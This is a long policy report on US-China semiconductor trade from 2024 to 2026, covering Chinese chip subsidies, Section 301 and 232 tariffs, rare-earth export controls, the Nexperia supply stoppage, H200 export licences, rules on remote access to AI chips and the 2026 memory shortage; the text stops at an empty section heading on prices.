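China's national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan, or close to $100 billion, in three rounds since 2014, and local governments have added their own money. This total doesn't measure subsidies, because the fund buys shares, which may keep or gain value. Much of the money also goes to advanced chips and equipment. In 2019, the OECD tried to isolate the subsidy by comparing the returns that government investors accepted with what private investors would have demanded. It found that total state support exceeded 30 percent of revenue at SMIC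 and at Tsinghua Unigroup, then YMTC's parent.

Cheap capital can greatly affect prices because a chip factory costs so much to build. For example, a plant might cost $4 billion and make 40,000 wafers a month. Private investors who want a 10 percent return need $400 million a year in profit, while a state fund that accepts 2 percent needs $80 million. Spread over 480,000 wafers a year, the difference is about $670 a wafer, and each wafer might sell for $2,000 to $3,000.

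Rhodium Group's 2023 capacity forecast gives some support to fears of a glut. It projects 2 million wafers a month of new capacity at 50 to 180 nanometres, with China's share rising from about 30 to 35 percent. These figures imply that world capacity would grow from about 4 million to 6 million wafers a month, and China's from 1.2 million to 2.1 million, though the totals are rough because the shares are rounded. Demand would have to grow by about 8 to 14 percent a year for three to five years to fill the new plants. But world sales of analogue chips, one of the main mature-node products, fell in both 2023 and 2024.

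The same arithmetic weakens the case against China in particular, since more than half of the planned capacity was in other countries.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in 2024 that the overcapacity was largely a myth because Chinese factories are replacing imports, and China's carmakers and electronics companies will absorb the output. China still buys many foreign chips that domestic ones could replace. In 2024 it imported about $386 billion worth of integrated circuits and exported about $160 billion, although some of those imports left again inside finished goods. SMIC's accounts are also consistent with his argument. In the third quarter of 2025 it used 96 percent of its capacity and got 86 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers.

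Full factories don't rule out a subsidised price war, however. Hua Hong ran at almost full capacity in 2024 with a gross margin of only about 10 percent, which suggests that it kept its lines busy by charging very low prices. Foreign companies also lose sales if Chinese chips replace imports. Texas Instruments gets about a fifth of its revenue from customers based in China. A glut there could hurt it badly even if no Chinese chips reached the United States, and an American tariff would not prevent that harm.

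The clearest damage so far is in silicon carbide, a material for chips that handle high voltages. Chinese producers expanded quickly, and wafer prices collapsed in 2024. Wolfspeed, the leading American producer, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, though it had also borrowed heavily to expand just as demand from electric-car makers slowed.

Elsewhere there has been little sign of the predicted glut. SMIC was reportedly raising some prices by about 10 percent at the end of 2025. TrendForce reported early in 2026 that foundries planned to raise prices on their older production lines, partly because AI servers need so many power-management chips and partly because TSMC and Samsung were closing old capacity. Such increases are what one would expect if Triolo was right about demand. The closures also leave buyers with fewer non-Chinese factories to turn to, which was the original worry about dependence.

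### The second Section 301 inquiry

Before the inquiry began, the Biden administration had decided to double the 2018 tariff on Chinese chips to 50 percent from 1 January 2025. The decision followed the four-year review of those tariffs, and the administration cited China's expansion in mature-node chips as a reason.

But the 2018 case was about forced technology transfer, and the tariff missed most Chinese chips because they arrive inside other goods. On 23 December 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative announced a new inquiry into China's "targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance" (USTR, 2024). The office asked specifically about Chinese chips inside cars, medical devices, telecoms equipment and other products. China declined formal consultations. The office received 26 written comments and held a hearing in March 2025, by which time President Trump had begun his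 second term.

The finding came on the last day of the 12 months the law allows. USTR concluded in its *Notice of Action* (2025) that China's policies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It counted more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors over 25 years. The last published market-share targets were 80 percent of sales in China and 56 percent in the international market. Chinese companies can reach such targets only by taking customers from foreign ones, and USTR treated this as a sign that the policy was designed to displace competitors.

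China's targets for chips do not show what it has achieved, and it has missed many of them. The notice contains no estimate of how far subsidies have lowered Chinese prices or how many sales American companies have lost, and Section 301 does not require one.

The new tariff applies to 18 product codes, including processors, memory, diodes, transistors and blank wafers. It does not distinguish between mature and advanced chips, so it would apply to CXMT's newest DRAM. It excludes finished goods, even though the inquiry covered the chips inside them.

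The tariff rate is zero for now and will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that the office must announce at least 30 days earlier. The statute allows the Trade Representative to postpone a response by only 180 days. Imposing a tariff immediately but setting it at zero let the office wait 18 months.

### China's minerals and the trade truce

In the notice, the office gave no reason for the delay. The most likely explanation is the truce that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to eight weeks earlier, after China threatened to cut off materials that American manufacturers could not quickly replace.

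Beijing had built up this threat in stages. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium. Chipmakers use gallium in lasers, radio chips and power chips, and optical fibre makers use germanium. China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium, mostly as a by-product of aluminium refining. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on exports of both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. China banned sales of both to the United States the following month.

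Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. These 17 metals have unusual magnetic and optical properties, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets that contain them. Ford had to close its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. China responded on 9 October with much wider controls, under which companies in other countries would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with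 256 or more layers. The design of these controls closely resembled that of US controls on foreign-made chips and machines.

Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. Soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and lowered some tariffs. China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including a dumping case against American analogue chips. Beijing's complaint in that case, about Texas Instruments and its rivals, was much like the one Washington makes about China.

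An immediate tariff increase in December could have broken the truce. In its finding, USTR cited China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony as proof that Beijing uses other countries' dependence to coerce them. Those restrictions, and the ones on rare earths, probably helped persuade Washington to delay the tariff. An opponent of tariffs could point out that China had imposed several of these restrictions in response to American measures.

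The United States and China have since extended the truce for short periods at a time. In September 2026 negotiators agreed to prolong it while they discussed a broader deal, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China has suspended a 24 percent tariff on American goods for the same two months but kept a 10 percent tariff in place, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The existing exclusions from the 2018 tariffs expire on 9 January, the day before the truce ends (Newsroom America, *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027*, 2026).

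The 50 percent tariff on chips will probably stay in place whatever happens in January. In October 2026 the Trade Representative continued first-term tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods because American companies had asked it to, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. That is the combined value of the first two tariff lists of 2018, and semiconductors were on the second.

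Washington has also applied the overcapacity argument to many more countries. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and harmed American commerce. It proposed duties of 15 to 20 percent on targets including China, a week after another meeting between Trump and Xi (The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). These cases concern manufacturing in general, and the zero rate on Chinese semiconductors is still due to end in June 2027.

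### The Nexperia stoppage

In October 2025 manufacturers lost a supply of very cheap chips from Nexperia, a company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts. It sells more than 100 billion of them a year for about $2 billion, or roughly two cents each. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

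The Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia on 30 September, the day after BIS issued the rule. It said it feared the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the executive. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption from the US restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

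China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester but packaged about 70 percent of its output in China, mainly at a plant in Dongguan. The ban therefore stopped chips made in Europe from reaching customers there.

Carmakers suffered most. A car contains hundreds of these parts, and a factory can't finish a control unit if one is missing. Other companies make near-identical parts, but a carmaker normally tests a new component for months before using it. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion), which is about half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

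China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after the truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Supply did not return to normal, because the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and the two halves of the company were no longer cooperating. Honda halted more production in Japan and China around the new year.

Supporters of restrictions can reasonably take the shortage as proof that dependence on cheap Chinese production is dangerous. The shortage is equally evidence that restrictions are dangerous, because it began with an American rule, a Dutch seizure and a Chinese export ban while chips were plentiful. A sudden ban on Chinese mature-node chips could stop American assembly lines in the same way, so there is a case for long notice periods like the five years in Section 5949.

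The purchasing ban and the tariff would have done little about this weakness. Section 5949 does not name Nexperia or Wingtech. Under the origin test customs officers now apply, a diode made from a Hamburg wafer would probably count as German even if it was packaged in Dongguan, so the importer would not owe the tariff on Chinese chips.

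## 2025–2026: semiconductor tariffs and licences for AI chips sold to China

In January 2026 President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of AI processors from any country, but exempted almost every American use of them. The same week, BIS began to consider licences for selling those processors to China. Together, the two measures let the US government tax each chip bound for China. But Beijing limited what its companies could buy, few chips reached China, and in November Nvidia said it would stop shipping them.

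### How Section 232 works

The Commerce Department can open a Section 232 case on its own or at the request of a company or another agency. It consults the Pentagon and has 270 days to tell the president whether imports of a product threaten national security. If it finds that they do, the president has 90 days to decide on a response and another 15 to put it into effect. The response can be a tariff at any rate, a limit on quantities, or talks with the exporting countries. If the talks produce no agreement within 180 days, the president can take other measures.

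Unlike Section 301, Section 232 doesn't require a foreign government to have done something objectionable. A president can therefore use it against friendly countries, which supply nearly all the AI hardware that Americans import.

The Commerce Department opened its semiconductor case in April 2025, according to the trade association SEMI. The case covered chips, the machines that make them and products that contain them. The commerce secretary reported on 22 December, five days before the deadline. According to the findings summarised in Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs.

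The secretary recommended a first phase of a small tariff and negotiations with other countries. After the negotiations, the second phase would be a broad tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

### Which chips pay the tariff

The first phase took effect on 15 January 2026. Trump's order defines the taxed processors by two measurements. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other is memory bandwidth. A processor owes the tariff if it falls in either of two bands:

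- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

Nvidia's H200, for example, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The same calculation for other processors, using the manufacturers' published speeds, shows how tightly the bands fit two products:

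| Processor | TPP | Bandwidth (GB per second) | In a taxed band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The tariff also applies to computers and parts that contain one of these processors. Someone who imports a server with eight H200s owes 25 percent of the value of the whole server. By contrast, an importer can avoid the Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips by buying the chips inside another product.

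Importers pay no tariff even on an H200 if they will use it in the United States for almost any ordinary purpose. The exemptions cover data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, factory equipment and the public sector. A "data center" must need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity load for AI, so a company with a 20-megawatt site would need another exemption. It might qualify as a "startup", a category that can include companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

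That leaves almost no one to pay the tariff except companies that import the chips to re-export them. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, from the law firm White & Case, describes the order as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

### The effect on American servers

About $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and importers paid the tariff on almost none of them. A 25 percent duty on them all would have come to about $36 billion. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes the untaxed imports to the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's technical bands probably matter more. Even if Trump abolished every exemption, Blackwell servers would not be taxed, because their processors are too powerful for either band. To tax the servers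 American companies are now buying, he would have to widen the bands too.

The tariff can't have done much to change where servers come from, either. Mexico and Taiwan were the main suppliers before it began, and the same rate, usually zero, applies to servers from both. The threat of a wider tariff may already be influencing where companies build new plants, but that wouldn't appear in import statistics yet.

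### The second phase

In his order, Trump said only that he might consider a broad tariff, depending on the negotiations. The White House fact sheet went a little further and mentioned broader tariffs and an offset programme in "the near future", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

The administration announced a deal with Taiwan the next day. Under the terms described by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once it has finished the plant, it can import 1.5 times the new capacity. The allowance seems to shrink as a reward for finishing, but the total stays the same. Suppose the plant will make 20,000 wafers a month:

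| | Duty-free imports | Made in the US | Total free of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| After completion | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Taiwan also promised at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support investment in the United States, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Other governments had negotiated protection from Section 232 chip tariffs in 2025, before any existed. The European Union obtained a 15 percent ceiling. South Korea obtained a promise of terms no worse than those of any later deal covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant a deal with Taiwan.

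These promises matter little until a broad tariff exists, and Trump does not appear to have imposed one by early December 2026. The commerce secretary was supposed to update him by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to change the first tariff. That update was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that officials were by then considering duties on consumer electronics and servers.

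In September, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times replied that tariffs would raise costs and distort investment without moving the industry (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). Beijing has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but American cloud companies also have reason to worry about costs.

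In December, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that don't build in the United States. The day before, the Trade Representative had published a Section 301 finding that South Korea has too much manufacturing capacity, and proposed duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods. In the finding, the Trade Representative criticised the concentration of the memory industry in two Korean companies, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

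One of those companies, SK hynix, owns Solidigm, which planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in upstate New York. SK hynix wanted to help pay for them with revenue from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, but the expansion needed American machines and Washington did not grant the export licences. Lee reports that Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plants. The export controls thus prevented the kind of investment that the tariff threats are meant to attract. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it doesn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2029.

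### What the Supreme Court changed

In 2025 Trump imposed many of his other tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control foreign transactions in an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Importers were claiming refunds by the end of April, according to updates from the customs broker behind Walczyk's *Sec 232 Tariffs on Semiconductors & Their Derivatives Effective Jan 15, 2026* (2026).

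The ruling left the January chip tariff in place because Trump had based it on Section 232, as JD Supra's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* notes. The Section 301 tariffs on China also stayed in place because the ruling did not affect their legal basis. The total tariff on a Chinese memory chip imported on its own fell from 60 percent to 50 percent, because the ruling removed a 10 percent emergency tariff connected with fentanyl but left the 50 percent Section 301 tariff.

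The ruling did very little to lower tariffs on AI servers. Trump had exempted chips and computers from his main emergency tariffs in April 2025, so importers had not been paying them on servers from Taiwan.

The more lasting effect is to limit how quickly a president can impose long-term tariffs. An emergency tariff could begin within days of an announcement. Trump's first replacement was a surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Longer-lasting tariffs now have to come mainly from Sections 232 and 301, which both require an investigation first. The semiconductor investigation is already complete, so Trump could order the second phase at short notice.

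### Licences for the H200

Since 2022, BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI processors to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay under the limits, most recently the H20. BIS restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance, if the US government received a 25 percent share.

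BIS published the rule in January. According to Pillsbury, it replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for processors with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while Blackwell processors don't. The exporter has to show that:

- the chip is on sale in the United States, and selling it to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
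- total shipments to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples in the United States
- the buyer has no military use for the chips, and will screen anyone who uses them remotely

For example, if American customers have received 400,000 H200s, Nvidia can send up to 200,000 to China. The supply condition was awkward from the start because H200s need HBM and memory was already scarce. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, raised this problem in a letter to the Commerce Department the day before the rule took effect.

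The review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to direct shipments from there to China. Each chip therefore has to be shipped to the United States first, where it is subject to the new tariff on arrival.

### One chip from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia declares a value of $20,000 when it imports an H200 module, and a Chinese company then buys it for $27,000. These prices are illustrative.

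| Step | What the US government collects |
|---|---|
| TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and it goes onto a module with its memory | Nothing |
| Nvidia imports the module into the United States | $5,000 (25% of $20,000) |
| A laboratory tests samples from the batch | Nothing, though Nvidia pays the laboratory |
| BIS grants an export licence | Nothing, because the law forbids licence fees |
| The module leaves for China | Nothing, but Nvidia gets no refund of the $5,000 |
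| The buyer brings it into China | Nothing; the buyer owes China 13% value-added tax, or $3,510 |

In this case Washington receives about 18.5 percent of the final price, less than the 25 percent Trump announced, because the tariff is based on the chip's value at import. It would receive $6,750 if Nvidia had to declare the price the Chinese customer pays. China's remaining 10 percent tariff on American goods should not apply, since China also determines a chip's origin by where the wafer was processed.

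The fifth step is unusual because importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback, but Trump's order forbids it for this tariff. Pillsbury points to a possible way around this. Companies can import goods for testing duty-free under a temporary bond if they send them out again within a set period. If customs officers accepted such bonds for H200s, the government would collect no duty on them.

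### Is it a tax on exports?

Charging Nvidia 25 percent when the chip left the country could have violated the Constitution, which states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this clause to a harbour charge and ruled that exporters did not have to pay it, because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the port services a ship used. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value has the same weakness. The same problem had already arisen in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China. Nvidia later reported that officials had not published a regulation to put the agreement into effect.

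Congress can tax imports, so collecting the money on arrival avoids the most direct conflict with the clause. Critics can reply that this is in effect an export tax, because the order exempts chips that stay in the country, taxes those that leave and withholds the usual refund. Section 232 is also supposed to address the threat of dependence on foreign suppliers, and it is hard to see how chips that pass through an American laboratory for a few days increase that dependence.

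The government has a reasonable defence. The duty is owed on arrival whether or not the chip later leaves the country, and a few domestic users, such as an established company with a small data centre, would also have to pay it. Congress grants drawback by statute, and exporters have no constitutional right to it. No court appears to have decided the question. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, but they need licences from the same government and have little reason to sue it.

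### How Beijing limited purchases

China was already discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before Washington allowed sales of the H200. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that data centres built with state money had to use Chinese AI chips. When the H200 rule came out in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents the chip could not enter the country. It also reported that companies had been warned to buy the chip only if necessary.

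Most of these instructions were private. Beijing could therefore loosen them for a favoured company, or for everyone, without having to repeal anything.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The United States had agreed to let each Chinese company buy up to 100,000, but only small batches were being delivered. Beijing was therefore probably restricting supply more than Washington was, although the American conditions may also have slowed deliveries.

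Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. That revenue was $89 billion, so sales to China were worth less than $890 million. At the price of $27,000 per chip used above, this would be fewer than 33,000 chips, and the tariff would have raised at most about $165 million.

On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that Nvidia would ship no more of the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia had sold chips under the H200 arrangement for only a few months.

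Nvidia had little need for revenue from China. Sales to China, including Hong Kong, were $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of the company's revenue. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its data-centre revenue alone was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Customers elsewhere were waiting for processors, so Nvidia could probably sell them most of what it did not send to China, though that may change when supply catches up with demand.

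### Did the H200 compete with Huawei?

Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers using American chips and software and take customers from Huawei. Opponents argued that the sales would give China more computing power. The H200 has about a third more processing performance than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

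Who is right depends largely on whether Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes. If it can, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's supply of AI chips without reducing Huawei's sales. If Huawei is short of customers, each H200 deprives it of revenue and of users who would help improve its software.

Huawei doesn't publish its output, and the available figures are forecasts. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. That target is difficult because the United States restricted Huawei's supply of HBM in 2024 and SMIC's equipment is limited.

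Huawei could probably sell all the chips it made in 2026, which supports the opponents' case in the short run. But Beijing was evidently worried about the longer run, since it turned away better chips while Chinese companies were short of them. Its purchasing limits give Huawei large customers with few alternatives, as American export controls did for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

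Chinese companies can use AI processors without importing them, for example by renting time on processors in Malaysia and sending their data there over the internet. American controls had mostly applied to the physical chip, so renting let Chinese companies use Blackwell processors that they could not buy.

BIS moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. Politicians had been paying close attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US prosecutors are examining whether it helped smuggle some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

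The main provision requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so the requirement still applies when a Chinese company rents through a Singapore subsidiary.

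"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 330 B200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company.

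A separate provision requires a licence for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Commerce Department decided that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are excluded, but the exporter has to report the shipment. The combined effect looks like this:

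| Who buys the chips, and where | Who will use them | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, Malaysia | American customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| Norwegian company, Norway | A Chinese company renting 500 H200s | No (7.9 million TPP) |
| Norwegian company, Norway | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H200s | Yes (15.8 million TPP) |
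| American cloud company, Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H200s | Yes, because of the customer |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in five growing markets. BIS can defend this by arguing that American companies are easier for it to inspect and punish, but the governments of those countries may see it as protectionism.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about the legality of some of these earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January.

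A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the new control doesn't seem to cover a data centre in Texas that rents processors to a Chinese company. The control also leaves out HBM sold separately, which has its own controls.

The rule also tightens foundries' checks on their customers. BIS introduced these checks in January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei processors. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless BIS or an allied government has vetted the designer, or the foundry can show otherwise, for instance because the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the designer isn't vetted, the new rule gives the foundry fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese designer may therefore find it harder to get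 even a permitted chip made in Taiwan.

BIS also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide that it had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The five-country list brings back a small part of that plan. Moolenaar called the new rule "an important step" in a statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### AI chips in the annual defence bill

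BIS wrote the H200 and data-centre rules and could reverse them without Congress's approval. Some members want to limit that power by adding export controls to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

In 2025, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, from the annual defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia that the White House supported (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in January 2026, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got it into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces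 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

All three are in the final text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe the main provisions:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Blackwell processors to China for 18 months.
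- The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would ban the use of American technology in several important tools that foreign companies can still sell there. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said that it was weaker than the original version.

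McGuire also said that the bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. Depending on the wording, this requirement could apply to the Texas data centre that the November rule does not seem to cover.

The House had not voted by 9 December, and the Senate and Trump would still have to approve the bill. A ban on Blackwell-class processors would not by itself end licences for the H200, an older and slower chip. The MATCH Act could matter more for memory, because CXMT and YMTC still depend on some Japanese and Dutch machines that American controls do not fully cover.

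## 2026: the memory shortage and what Chinese makers can supply

Memory makers sold about $193 billion worth of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, mostly because prices rose. AI data centres take so much of the supply that companies making PCs, phones and cars struggle to get enough. The Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC are adding capacity quickly, which helps buyers everywhere a little. Letting American companies buy freely from them would probably help much less, because CXMT already sells all the memory it can make.

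### Why AI made ordinary memory scarce

A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*. The chips in an HBM stack are larger, and one bad chip can ruin the whole stack. Both kinds of memory start on the same production lines, so a company that makes more HBM has fewer wafers left for ordinary DRAM.

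Suppose a company moves 100,000 wafers a month from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and each wafer used to hold 2,000 gigabytes. It loses 200 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM a month, enough for 12.5 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. It gains about 67 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 174,000 AI processors with 384 gigabytes each.

The same calculation for a company's whole output, where 100 is what it could make if it produced no HBM, looks like this:

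| Share of wafers used for HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| 40% | 60 | 13 | 73 |

ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* estimates that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron use about 40 percent of their wafers for HBM. A company that raised its share from 20 to 40 percent would make a quarter less ordinary DRAM, and would need a third more wafers to make as much as before.

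AI data centres also need huge amounts of ordinary DRAM, so HBM is only part of the explanation. This is partly because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make heavy use of general-purpose processors. According to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网, revenue from DDR memory, the kind in servers and PCs, grew 500 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. HBM revenue almost doubled, so HBM's share of the DRAM market fell.

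Some ordinary DRAM now earns higher margins than HBM. The leading companies could move wafers back to ordinary DRAM fairly easily, as ChinaTalk explains, but their expensive stacking equipment would then sit idle, and they have HBM contracts to fulfil. Moving the wafers might not help laptop makers much anyway. TrendForce expects manufacturers to keep shifting capacity towards servers, and the supply of DRAM for PCs may shrink in 2027, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). CSIS cites estimates that 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips made this year will go to data centres.

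Flash became scarce as well. AI servers need a lot of it, and manufacturers have diverted production towards DRAM, according to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional?*

New plants can't relieve the shortage quickly. Micron is building two in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest, and Counterpoint expects most of the industry's big new plants to start production only in 2028. The Wire China reported that the research firm IDC projected supply growth in 2026 of 16 percent for DRAM and 17 percent for flash, which would be respectable in a normal year. Memory makers are also wary of building too much because past booms have ended in gluts and idle factories.

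### What happened to prices

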